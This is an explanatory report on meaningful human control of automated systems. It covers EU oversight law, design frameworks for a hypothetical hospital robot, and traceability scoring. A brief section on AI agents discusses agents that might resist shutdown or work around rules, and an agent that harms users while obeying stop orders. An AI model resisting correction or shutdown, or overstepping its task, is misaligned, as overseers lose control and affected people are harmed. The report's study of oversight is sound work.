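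The patient's claim to control has limits. A patient cannot demand a treatment that the doctor believes would only do harm, and an unconscious patient cannot decide anything. A surgeon supervising a robot may have as little time to react as a driver, and the patient's control then consists mostly of what they agreed to beforehand. But when there is time, the doctor needs control over the medical judgement, and the patient needs control over what the treatment should achieve and whether to have it at all.

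### The official and the applicant

European Union law has two rules on the use of software in decisions about jobs, loans, benefits and similar matters. One is mainly about the person who oversees the software, and the other about the person it affects.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing claims for public benefits and judging whether a traveller is a security risk. The company that provides such a system must design it so that, to the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, its overseers can:

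- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions for some police and border uses.

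Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do these things, whether or not they actually do them. If an official could overturn any score but approved every one in a few seconds, that would not show that the provider had broken the rule. The article also gives the applicant no say, although the Act separately entitles people to an explanation of some decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

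An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve", according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and do more than make a token gesture. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, which concerned a woman who was refused a loan after a German credit agency calculated a score for her. The court ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally decides. Article 36 made a similar point about the fire button.

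Article 22 has applied since May 2018. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU law already regulates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If a company's software rejects a job applicant in December 2026, the applicant can therefore rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but the company does not yet have to comply with Article 14. In a separate bill of November 2025, the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even if a human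 could have made the decision.

If a case like Eyal Weizman's at the US embassy fell under both rules, they would address much of what went wrong. Article 14 would have helped the officer, and a right to contest the decision would have helped Weizman.

### Agents that accept correction

For general AI agents, which carry out tasks such as research or programming for a user, control often means that the agent accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Microsoft took this approach in a draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intended a revised version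 to guide development from 2027.

This kind of control matters most for an agent that might otherwise resist, but it leaves a lot out. In Baum and colleagues' example, the professor's email agent could obey every order to stop and still turn away her students for a week if she didn't notice the problem. Stopping can also be the wrong response. A car that shut down in the fast lane would endanger everyone behind it, which is one reason the AI Act refers to stopping in a *safe* state.

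### Different facts or different concepts?

The table compares the domains. It simplifies them, since each has exceptions.

| Domain | Who should have control | Over what | Time scale | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Planners, commanders and operators | Targets, and the area and duration of an attack | From days before an attack to seconds before impact | Prevent unlawful harm, keep someone accountable, and keep decisions to kill human |
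| Driving | The driver, and the designers who decide when the car asks for help | The car's movement | Seconds, after years of design | Avoid crashes and place responsibility fairly |
| Medicine | The doctor and the patient | Medical judgement (doctor); goals and consent (patient) | Usually days or weeks, but seconds in surgery | Treat the patient safely and in line with the patient's values |
| Public decisions | The official and the person affected | The decision and any challenge to it | Days to months | Prevent errors and protect people's rights |
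| AI agents | The developer and authorised users | What the agent does, and whether it keeps running | At any point during a task | Keep people able to correct or stop the agent |

Abbink and colleagues note that different applications require different kinds of control and raise at least partly different problems. The editors decline to settle on one notion for their handbook. But different requirements do not by themselves show that there are several concepts of control. For example, a safe distance between two cars is longer at 130 km/h than at 30 km/h, although "safe" means the same at both speeds.

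Liu and Xu defend a single concept of control, with the amount required depending on the risk. AI may handle routine, low-risk tasks alone, make suggestions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support a person who makes the final decision when the risk is high. Emergency braking is a problem for this scheme, because the risk is high and nobody has time to make a final decision. Liu and Xu could reply that people made the decision earlier, when they specified the conditions under which the car should brake. This would keep the single concept, but then risk alone could not determine when a person has to decide.

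One way to test whether control is a single concept is to imagine that two domains had the same facts and check whether their requirements would still differ. If a bank had to decide on every loan within two seconds, a human reviewer would be as little use as a driver warned too late, and the bank would have to rely on limits people had set in advance. If a driver had a week to consider each manoeuvre, she could reasonably be expected to check the car's plan, as an official should check a score. Here the requirements differ only because the facts do. People can also fail in the same way in every domain by being present without controlling much, like the driver who jiggles the wheel and the employee who approves every score.

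The patient's claim does not pass this test. Even if the doctor had unlimited time and understood the software perfectly, the patient would still be entitled to refuse the treatment. Under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions, an applicant may contest an automated decision even if it was correct. These rights exist because the decision is about that person's life, not because the patient or applicant is better at catching mistakes. Shutdown is different again. An agent that stopped on command for someone who did not understand what it was doing would meet Microsoft's shutdown requirement, but its user would not satisfy the tracing condition.

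A single definition can still cover all of this if it requires only that control be substantive enough to serve its purpose, such as preventing errors or respecting a person's authority over their own life. But researchers can learn very little from that definition about what to measure until someone states the purpose. Where two domains share a purpose and only the facts differ, researchers may be able to reuse a measure. For example, they could adapt a takeover test for drivers to surgeons who supervise a robot by changing the time limits, but the test would not show whether the patient had agreed to the operation.

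## How do designers turn the concept into requirements?

To give people meaningful human control over a system, engineers have to build specific features, such as an alarm, a release lever or a log. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out which features a system needs. Their proposals are easiest to compare using one example, a hospital robot that must give way in an emergency.

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) is a study of a hospital that had a delivery robot. Suppose another hospital buys a similar robot to carry medicines and linen between wards. When a patient's heart stops, a team runs down the corridor with a crash cart, a trolley of emergency equipment, and the robot has to get out of the way.

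### Effective control and meaningful control

The hospital wants deliveries to arrive on time. It also wants a dying patient to take priority over clean sheets, and someone to be answerable if that goes wrong. Boardman and Butcher, two British defence researchers, distinguished these aims for military AI in 2019. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish summarise the distinction as one between *effective* control, which helps a system perform well, and *meaningful* control, which helps people meet their ethical and legal obligations.

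For a hospital delivery robot, punctuality and meaningful human control are separate requirements. If a technician can restart a stalled robot from a screen within seconds, nearly every delivery may be on time even if nobody has thought about emergencies. If a nurse has to check each corridor before the robot enters it, somebody is responsible for what happens there, but the medicines arrive late.

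The two kinds of control also overlap, because a nurse with no time to react has neither. Boardman and Butcher described human control in general as the ability to make timely, informed choices that lead to the best operational outcomes. A later NATO research group described it similarly, in terms of achieving desired effects and preventing undesired ones. Neither description mentions law or ethics, so a designer who worked only from these could provide effective control and think the job was finished.

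Boardman and McNeish also discuss *nominal* control, in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy or take the blame, but gives them no real influence. The hospital would have nominal control if it appointed a "robot safety lead" who had never seen the robot move.

### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted to make tracking and tracing usable for engineers. Their group, which included engineers, philosophers and designers, brainstormed possible solutions and sorted them into four properties. They illustrated the properties with cars and hiring software, but the same properties apply to the hospital.

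The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers already define an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated car can drive, such as certain types of road. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend this to what a system *ought* to do. For example, perhaps the robot should avoid crossing the emergency department at certain hours, even if it is able to.

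The hospital's designers could define this domain by interviewing nurses, porters and patients and writing down rules, such as "clear the corridor within five seconds of a cardiac arrest call" and "never wait in a doorway". They could enforce some of the rules with geofencing, software that keeps a machine out of certain areas. An inspector could read the rules, ask whom the designers consulted, and stage cardiac arrest calls with the robot in different places.

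Moral limits are harder to enforce. Pulling over would be a mistake if the robot were carrying blood for the patient whose heart has stopped. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that these limits will stay blurred, and want people, not the machine, to decide when to depart from them. So the inspector should also check that staff know who can tell the robot to keep going.

People and machines also need *compatible representations* of the task, who is doing what, and each other's limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that a driver and a car may each treat the other as being in control. In the hospital, staff might assume the robot responds to the alarm they hear over the loudspeakers, when it responds to a radio signal that doesn't reach the basement.

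A designer has to choose how much the robot should represent about the people around it. It may only need to detect where they are and how fast they are moving, or it may need to recognise that someone is pushing a crash cart. Lights on the robot could show staff which way it is about to turn. An inspector could ask staff what the robot will do when the alarm sounds, then sound the alarm and compare their answers with what it does. The robot's software also contains assumptions about people, for instance that they walk along corridors, and the inspector could check these against video of a real emergency.

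Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take their rule for *ability and authority* from Flemisch and other researchers: people should not have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. If the hospital makes porters responsible for keeping corridors clear, it must allow them to move the robot, and they must be physically able to. The designer might add a lever that releases the brakes so that one person can push the robot aside, because a robot halted by a stop button would still block the corridor.

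An inspector could time a porter doing this and repeat the test a year later, since people lose skills they rarely use. A NATO team developed six dimensions of control that would make a useful checklist: the freedom to choose among possible actions, the means to change what the system does, the time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The porter with the lever has the means, but may not have the time at night, when one porter covers four floors.

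Finally, *explicit links* should connect what the machine does to the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and after an incident, investigators should easily be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

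The designer would need a record, linked to the robot's log, of who set the five-second rule and why. An inspector could pick one occasion when the robot blocked a corridor, try to trace it to particular decisions, and ask the people who made them whether they had considered emergencies. Even a complete record may not settle who is responsible. If the robot missed the alarm because the IT department had changed the wireless network, the log would list many contributors, and perhaps none of them thought the robot was their concern.

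Other researchers have since based questionnaires on the four properties. An inspector who relied on questionnaires alone would not discover that the robot cannot receive the alarm in the basement, because staff who believed it could would confidently say so.

### Who decides what, and when

The designer still has to divide the decisions between the robot and the staff. A *team design pattern* is a reusable description of who decides what and when. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five patterns and what each requires of people. The table applies them to the hospital.

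| Pattern | How the hospital robot would work | What people need |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time control | A porter steers it remotely, or watches and steps in | Awareness of the current situation |
| Distributed real-time control | A porter watches its camera while ward staff report emergencies | Awareness across the whole team, even if each member knows only part |
| Prior control | Staff set its route and its response to alarms before it leaves | The ability to foresee what it will encounter |
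| Goal-based control | Staff give it a destination and it plans the route | The same foresight, and an understanding of how it turns goals into actions |
| Human-machine teaming | Robot and staff coordinate when necessary and otherwise work separately | Well-founded trust in the robot as a team member |

Prior control depends on foresight. In an example from van Diggelen and colleagues, an operator plans a drone's route over a village so that it avoids sacred buildings. If the drone meets a funeral procession the operator did not anticipate, the operator may have lost meaningful control, even though the drone is following its instructions exactly. The same problem would arise in the hospital if the robot were instructed to pull into an alcove when the alarm sounds, but someone had filled the alcove with spare beds.

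The limits Wood would set on weapons in advance depend on foresight in the same way. An inspector therefore needs to consider both the written instructions and how well the people who wrote them knew the corridors.

Real-time control requires constant attention and a reliable connection. The patterns lower in the table require less attention but generally need more sophisticated machines, and van Diggelen and colleagues think they make it harder to hold someone responsible. When many people share control, it is harder to tell who made a decision, and when control is indirect, the person in charge can evade responsibility more easily. They therefore want a compelling reason for choosing a more complex pattern, such as events that move too fast for people, poor communications, or too many machines to supervise. They recommend simpler patterns for tasks that are unpredictable and risky.

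A cardiac arrest is fast, unpredictable and risky, so this advice supports both kinds of pattern. Van Diggelen and colleagues hope that human-machine teaming will eventually combine their advantages, but in 2025 they considered AI too limited for it. Better AI would remove only part of the difficulty, because they say people build trust in a machine gradually, by working with it.

The hospital could instead mix patterns. Van Diggelen and colleagues call their own five patterns somewhat arbitrary. Designers choose what people control, when they control it and who controls it. Each choice has three options, which makes 27 combinations, and Van Diggelen and colleagues consider all of them viable. The robot could follow a preset rule for pulling over, while a porter handles exceptions such as the full alcove or the urgent blood. This takes less attention than constant supervision, but the hospital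 has to keep a porter available and make sure the robot can call one.

### Changing the robot's autonomy during use

Under *variable autonomy*, the machine's share of decisions changes during use. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) applies the idea to firefighting. It would also suit the hospital, where the robot could normally drive itself but hand control to a porter when the alarm sounds.

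*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) argues that letting control move back and forth between person and machine ensures meaningful human control, because people can take over when it matters without managing every detail. The paper sees drawbacks in every fixed role. A person who approves each action can slow the system down, a supervisor may trust the machine too much or too little, and a person outside the loop loses skills.

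Methnani and colleagues add that designers of such a system have to consider which functions can be transferred, in what contexts, and what the operator knows and can do, and that meaningful human control requires these same considerations. This is a good reason to expect better designs, but it does not establish that variable autonomy ensures control, because designers can consider an operator's abilities and still misjudge them.

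*Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 papers on the subject and found that designs differ in who initiates a change, which aspects of autonomy change, when the changes are determined, and why they occur. The hospital's plan does not fully answer these questions. "Hand control to a porter when the alarm sounds" gives the trigger, but does not specify whether the porter steers the robot or only chooses where it stops. It also omits what the robot does if no porter answers.

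A worse problem with the plan is that the porter, like the driver of an automated car, receives control when there is least time to use it. In the hospital, it would probably be safer for the robot to pull over by itself as soon as it receives the alarm, then wait for a person to release it.

Too much autonomy and too little can both do harm. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a care robot that helps older people take their medicine. Some people need only a spoken reminder, but those with dementia may need the robot to do much more. If the robot does too little, someone may miss a dose, and if it does too much, they may lose their sense of independence. Reinmund and colleagues also ask who should be accountable if control changes unexpectedly.

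Research on variable autonomy does not yet answer this question well. In the review, 14 of the 28 experiments took place in simulations and 14 in physical settings, mostly purpose-built ones such as indoor obstacle courses. Eleven used students as participants. The researchers typically measured errors, completion time, workload and similar results. There is evidence that changing a robot's autonomy can improve its performance, but Reinmund and colleagues found few, if any, studies that connected variable autonomy with responsibility. The evidence mostly concerns what Boardman and Butcher call effective control.

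### A framework for any domain

Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft who led the analysis of three car crashes discussed earlier, proposes a more general approach in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025). Calvert argues that interpretations of the concept have diverged and need a common structure. The paper derives nine principles from work on defence, driving and healthcare, and from related ideas such as certification. It builds on an approach to automated cars from Calvert, Johnsen and George, in *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*.

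Calvert's method is to map everyone and everything that influences the machine, according to their distance from it. For the hospital robot, the map would have three levels:

- closest are the robot itself, the porter who uses it and any remote supervisor;
- further away are the manufacturer, staff training, and the robot's surroundings, including the people and equipment it meets;
- furthest away are government, regulators and society.

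The map also shows how each part can improve. In *proximal updating*, the people or systems closest to the task learn from experience. For example, a porter discovers that the robot hesitates at swing doors, or the robot's software adjusts to them. In *distal updating*, someone further from the task deliberately makes a change, such as new software, retraining or a stricter rule. Calvert also calls for redundancy, which the theory of meaningful human control had not included. For example, the robot might have both a microphone that detects the alarm when the radio signal fails and the lever that lets staff push it aside.

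A map like this can reveal missing connections. For example, the nurses who see the robot block a corridor may have no way to tell the manufacturer. An inspector could follow one complaint from the ward and record whether it led to a change and how long that took.

Calvert mostly treats learning as an improvement, which is too optimistic. Matthias's robot dog learned to gallop through experience. The hospital's robot might learn to save time by waiting close to the lifts, where a crash team needs to pass, and the staff might learn to ignore its warning lights. An inspector would have to repeat the original tests after each significant change.

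The map is also more useful for tracing than for tracking. It can show who can influence the robot and what training they need, but Calvert acknowledges that tracking is harder to capture, because someone must define and validate the relevant human reasons for each system. For example, a person has to write the rule that a cardiac arrest takes priority over clean sheets before the map can include it. Calvert and others have also devised the cascade approach, which scores traceability in cars.

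### How much control is enough?

Calvert calls the framework "domain-agnostic" and its principles universally applicable. It can probably describe almost any system, because nearly every machine has designers, users, surroundings and a government. But Calvert did not test it on a working system, and the paper's healthcare example leaves much undecided. Calvert says developers of diagnostic software should specify whether physicians, hospitals or suppliers hold ultimate responsibility, and define when a physician must step in, but does not say who should be responsible. Calvert also suggests that physicians approve each diagnosis, which Matthias thought would defeat the purpose of such software.

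Calvert leaves open how much control is enough. The paper describes the details of joint control as too specific to generalise, and recommends adapting the framework in three steps: identify the domain's constraints, decide where people must intervene and how to reduce the risks, and check the result with those involved. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a similar position. They hold that a system that completely lacks one of their four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still fall short. They call for "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis" to decide how much of each property is enough.

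Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, concludes that designers should fit a robot to the working culture of the unit, not to the organisation as a whole. *How do people react to a robot colleague?* reports that staff on a post-natal ward were delighted with a delivery robot called TUG, while staff on a cancer ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it couldn't tell whether it had come at a good time. Summarising Mutlu and Forlizzi's study, Boinot notes that the post-natal unit had fewer critical situations and a worker who was always there to load the linen. Whether a robot should give way also depends on the setting. *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart!* (2025) describes a crash cart turned into a seemingly autonomous robot to assist emergency teams, which has to go towards the patient.

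However, leaving the amount of control to local judgement lets the organisation that wants the robot decide whether its own control is sufficient. Suppose one hospital gives its robot five seconds to clear a corridor and another gives its robot thirty. Both have written rules, trained staff and complete logs, so both could say that they had followed Calvert and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. An inspector could confirm that each robot met its own hospital's limit, but not that thirty seconds was acceptable. The debate on weapons has the same gap. According to the article from the Modern War Institute, experts need more consensus on the threshold itself. Liu and Xu would match human authority to risk, but the risk of carrying linen, normally low, rises when the alarm sounds.

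A hospital also can't avoid the choice by asking for as much of all four properties as possible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect that improving any of them will lead to more meaningful control, but improving one can undermine another. If the robot announced every turn, people could predict its movements better, until they got tired of the announcements and stopped listening. If anyone in the building could stop it, more people would have authority over it, including visitors who don't know that it is carrying blood.

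Local judgement would be more credible if the hospital did not judge its own work. A regulator could require emergency staff, rather than the people who want the robot, to set the time limit before the hospital buys it, based on how long a crash team takes to reach a patient. It could also require an outside inspector to test the limit. The limit could still differ between maternity and intensive care, and the regulator would not need to know the right number of seconds for every ward.

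## Can traceability be scored?

The tracing condition is harder to check than, for example, how long a hospital robot takes to clear a corridor, because it concerns what people understand about a system and whether they know they are responsible for it. The *cascade approach* is a method for scoring a system's *traceability*, which is how well it meets this condition. *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems* (Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues, 2019) proposed the method for automated cars, and *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) later explained how it works.

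### The lowest score decides

An assessor answers four questions about a system, each with a score from 0 to 5:

1. How much operational control does anyone or anything exert? In a car, this means steering, braking and accelerating.
2. How involved is a person?
3. How well can a person understand the system and interact with it?
4. How well does a person understand their moral responsibility for it?

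The first two questions are needed because there is no human control to trace if nobody and nothing is driving the car, or if no person is involved in controlling it. The last two restate the tracing condition.

Everyone who might be in control, such as the driver or a designer, gets a score on each question, and the assessor keeps the highest. The assessor then compares that score with the result of the previous step and carries the lower one forward as the *critical score*, so no step can raise the result. The last critical score is the traceability score.

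Santoni de Sio and colleagues give the example of a car that a person can either drive or leave to drive itself. The critical scores were 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the car's traceability was 2 out of 5. Something was clearly operating the car and a person was involved, but people had a poor understanding of how the system worked in practice and of their own responsibility. The experts at Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop saw a similar weakness in real cars, and noted that some drivers do not know which mode their car is in.

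Those four scores should not be averaged, because a strength in one area should not make up for a weakness in another. Their average is 3.25, which looks much better than 2. But a driver who fully accepts responsibility for a car and has no idea what it will do next should not get half credit for traceability.

A hypothetical truck convoy shows why a single weakness can be decisive. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) describes three trucks, with the second and third following the first automatically. The lead driver swerves to avoid roadworks. The second truck cannot safely copy such a sharp turn, so 1.5 seconds before reaching the roadworks, it signals its driver to take over. The driver has been monitoring the truck as required but cannot react in time, and crashes. In a simulator study cited in the paper, professional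 truck drivers needed 2 to 3 seconds on average to take over, even when they had been monitoring.

Calvert and colleagues assessed this case without scoring it. They concluded that someone or something always had operational control, but that nobody had meaningful control when the truck handed over to its driver. They added that meaningful control was missing even before the crash, when nothing seemed wrong. An assessor using the cascade might have given the second driver high scores for involvement and responsibility but 0 for the ability to interact with the truck, which would have made the final score 0. The assessor could have worked this out before the trucks left the depot.

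### Whose scores, and which formula?

Keeping the highest score on each question can give a misleading result, because the scores may belong to different people. Suppose the engineers of the delivery robot that blocked an ambulance score 5 for understanding it and 0 for moral responsibility, while its supervisor scores 1 for understanding and 5 for responsibility. The highest scores are 5 and 5, so if the first two questions also score 5, the robot gets a perfect traceability score even though no single person meets the tracing condition. An assessor could avoid this by running the cascade separately for each person and keeping the best final score, which here would be the supervisor's 1.

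The choice of formula matters too. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, simulated a self-driving car that overtakes a cyclist 200 times and learns from its experience. They calculated tracing as knowledge multiplied by capacity, because knowing how to drive does not help someone who cannot move or give instructions. They calculated meaningful human control as tracking plus tracing, with equal weights, but acknowledge that this choice was arbitrary and that there is no evidence for or against it.

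Multiplying two scores can rank people differently from taking the lower one. Suppose one supervisor scores 0.9 for knowledge and 0.3 for capacity on a scale from 0 to 1, and another scores 0.5 for both. Multiplying puts the first supervisor slightly ahead (0.27 to 0.25), but taking the lower score puts the second well ahead (0.5 to 0.3). Adding the tracking and tracing scores has a further drawback, because a car that responds very well to human reasons could get a respectable total even with a tracing score of zero.

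In the simulation, "knowledge" grew each time the car tried to pass the cyclist. Calvert and Mecacci also assumed that the driver or the designers were aware of their role, and left moral awareness out of the calculation. The tracing score could therefore rise without any person learning anything, and so without any change in the condition it is supposed to represent. They offer the simulation as a demonstration and invite other researchers to improve the formulas.

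### A robot that passes on moral decisions

Verhagen and colleagues wanted to use the cascade for teams of firefighters and robots. They chose to measure tracing partly because Veluwenkamp had argued that tracing alone should determine who is responsible. Rotterdam's fire department already sends robots into buildings that are too dangerous for people. The robots carry thermal cameras and fire hoses, and firefighters mostly steer them remotely.

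Verhagen and colleagues propose a design in which a more autonomous robot explores the building and makes most decisions itself. When it recognises that a decision is *morally sensitive*, meaning it could affect somebody's welfare, rights or values, it hands the decision to a human operator. One such decision is whether to send in firefighters to rescue a victim when the building may collapse. The robot explains the situation and why it has kept a decision or handed it to the operator, who can take over any decision at any time.

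The operator therefore has to make the decisions the robot passes on and notice any morally sensitive ones it wrongly keeps. To help the robot recognise such decisions, Verhagen and colleagues planned to ask people to rate situations on a seven-point scale from "not morally sensitive" to "extremely morally sensitive", and to say which features mattered most, such as the number of victims or how long the fire had been burning. A statistical model would then predict how sensitive a new situation was, and the robot would pass on any decision above a set threshold.

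If the designers set this threshold low, the robot passes on so many decisions that the operator may not keep up, but if they set it high, the robot keeps more decisions that a person should have made. Verhagen and colleagues say the robot might make a moral decision unnoticed if the operator has either too much or too little work.

### Two operators

Verhagen and colleagues apply the cascade to a single operator. They split the third question into two scores, one for understanding the robot and one for the ability to interact with it. The critical scores, c1 to c4, are:

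- c1 = the higher of the operator's and the robot's operational control;
- c2 = the lower of c1 and the operator's involvement;
- c3 = the lowest of c2, the operator's understanding of the robot, and the operator's ability to interact with it;
- c4 = the lower of c3 and the operator's grasp of their moral responsibility.

The final traceability score is c4.

They compare two imaginary operators. One has too much to do and gets critical scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0. The other lacks experience and gets 3, 3, 2 and 2. The table shows their critical scores alongside one invented set of original scores that would produce them.

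| Question | Overloaded operator: original score | Critical score | Inexperienced operator: original score | Critical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control (higher of operator and robot) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Involvement | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Understanding / ability to interact | 4 / 0 | 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 |
| Grasp of moral responsibility | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The inexperienced operator has the higher final score, 2 against 0, but the overloaded operator has only one problem. If the robot sent fewer messages and the overloaded operator's ability to interact rose from 0 to 3, the final score would also rise from 0 to 3. The inexperienced operator's final score would stay at 2 after an improvement on any one question, because two other scores of 2 would remain.

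Verhagen and colleagues conclude that the overloaded operator's score is easier to improve because it results from one low score rather than three. That isn't always true, since a single training course might raise all three of the inexperienced operator's low scores, whereas relieving the overloaded operator might mean hiring a second person for every robot.

The critical scores also hide information. Because the overloaded operator scored 0 on the third question, the fourth critical score has to be 0 too, whether the operator takes moral responsibility seriously or has never thought about it. To find out what needs to change, an assessor has to look at the original scores, as Verhagen and colleagues recommend.

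The first step causes a different problem for this kind of team. If the scores for operational control reflect how much of the work each side does, an operator and a robot who share it equally might get 3 each. The team's traceability could then never exceed 3, the higher of the two scores, while a robot that did everything by itself could reach 5. The method is meant for teams that share control, so it should not penalise them for doing so. An assessor could solve this by scoring how well the human and robot together control the task, since the step only needs to establish that somebody or something is operating the system.

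### Counting interventions

The cascade depends on an assessor's judgement. For a measure they could count, Verhagen and colleagues used *signal detection theory*, which sorts a person's responses by whether there was something to detect. They applied it to the decisions that the robot keeps for itself. Some of these are in fact morally sensitive, so the robot is wrong to keep them, and the operator may or may not take over.

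| | Operator takes over | Operator does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| The decision is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The decision is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The *hit rate* is the share of morally sensitive decisions that the operator takes over (hits / (hits + misses)). The *true discovery rate* is the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary (hits / (hits + false alarms)).

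Suppose the robot assigns itself 100 decisions, 10 of which are morally sensitive. A careful operator takes over 8 of those 10, plus 4 that are not sensitive. The hit rate is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent, and the true discovery rate is 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent.

Another operator doesn't trust the robot and takes over all 100 decisions. This gives 10 hits, no misses and 90 false alarms. The hit rate is 100 per cent, even though the operator hasn't distinguished moral decisions from routine ones. The problem shows up in the true discovery rate, which is only 10 per cent. The operator might be making every decision well, but the robot is no more useful to the fire department than the remote-controlled one it had before.

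The true discovery rate can also mislead, because it depends on how often the robot makes mistakes. Suppose engineers improve the robot so that only 20 of every 1,000 decisions it keeps are morally sensitive. The careful operator, performing exactly as before, takes over 16 of those 20 (still 80 per cent) and about 44 of the other 980 (still 4 in 90). The true discovery rate falls from 67 to 27 per cent, although the operator is no worse and the robot is much better. A researcher comparing two robots should therefore report how often the operator took over decisions that were *not* sensitive, which has not changed.

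Neither rate measures whether the operator made a good decision after taking over. Both also leave out the decisions that the robot correctly handed to the operator, which may be most of the moral decisions in a fire. Someone also has to judge beforehand which decisions are morally sensitive. If the tester relied on the same questionnaire that the engineers used to build the robot, the tester and the robot could overlook the same morally sensitive decision, and the tester would count the operator's not taking over as a correct rejection.

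### What five experts thought

In a study published in 2024, Verhagen and colleagues put these ideas to five experts in an online focus group lasting about 90 minutes. Two came from computer science and one each from engineering, law and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. All had published on meaningful human control, four of them on how to operationalise it. The researchers presented six statements, worded provocatively to start an argument.

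| Statement | How the experts responded |
|---|---|
| Researchers can operationalise tracing only with subjective measures | One suggested testing objectively whether an operator can predict what the robot will do in a particular situation |
| The cascade covers every aspect of tracing | Some thought it missed something; most said this depends on the context |
| A minimum final score should determine whether tracing is sufficient | All preferred to aim for the highest possible score |
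| If operators miss a decision because they don't realise it is morally sensitive, the robot is not under meaningful human control | Most saw this as a sign of low control; all wanted to know why the operator didn't realise |
| If operators realise this but are too overloaded to act, the robot is still under meaningful human control | All disagreed |
| The hit rate matters for control, but the true discovery rate does not | Two said that they agreed |

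The researchers grouped the discussion into six themes: the value of the cascade, control as a spectrum, outcomes as proxies for control, the importance of context and assumptions, the role of the designer, and the possibility of operationalising control without numbers.

Most of the experts found the cascade useful, and none knew of a better way to quantify tracing. They wanted to see the score for each step as well as the final score, because this would help show which of two robots was easier to correct. One thought that the scores could give an indication, but that a person should then judge whether the tracing condition was met.

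Two experts said explicitly that control is a spectrum, and the rest seemed to agree. On this view, no system has or lacks meaningful human control completely. Calvert and Mecacci likewise treat control as a ratio instead of a yes-or-no property. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) describes meaningful human control as a principle to guide design, not "an end-state".

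The experts rejected a pass mark partly for this reason and partly because the scores are subjective. If one assessor would give a 3 where another would give a 2, whether a score reaches a pass mark of 3 might depend only on who did the assessing. One expert objected to trying to quantify everything, and hoped that the cascade could "inform decision-making without automating it".

This is a good argument against a pass mark for the final score, but a fire chief still has to decide whether the robot may enter a building, and "as high as possible" doesn't help with that decision. Some components of the score can have a sensible minimum. If a truck gives its driver 1.5 seconds to take over and drivers need at least 2, we can reject the design without deciding how much control is enough. The experts came close to setting a limit when they agreed that an overloaded operator lacks control.

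### What a missed decision means

The experts were more cautious about outcomes. An operator might consider the risks carefully, send in a rescue team and see the floor collapse under them, yet still have had as much control as anyone could. Conversely, an operator might fall asleep while the robot happens to make no mistakes. As one expert put it, a system can be under meaningful human control "and show very questionable outcomes".

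They therefore regarded outcomes as indirect evidence, and two of them warned against judging control from a single case. One said that enough situations would give a very good overall picture. More cases reduce the effect of luck, but they don't correct an unsound measure. The operator who takes over every decision would have a perfect hit rate however many decisions were counted.

Overload was the exception, since the experts all took misses caused by overload as a sign that control was lacking. One described the problem as "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility", the same mismatch that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to avoid. Operators who lack the capacity to act lack control, even if they have the authority to step in and know that the decision is a moral one. The second truck driver in the convoy had both the authority and the awareness but couldn't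 steer in time.

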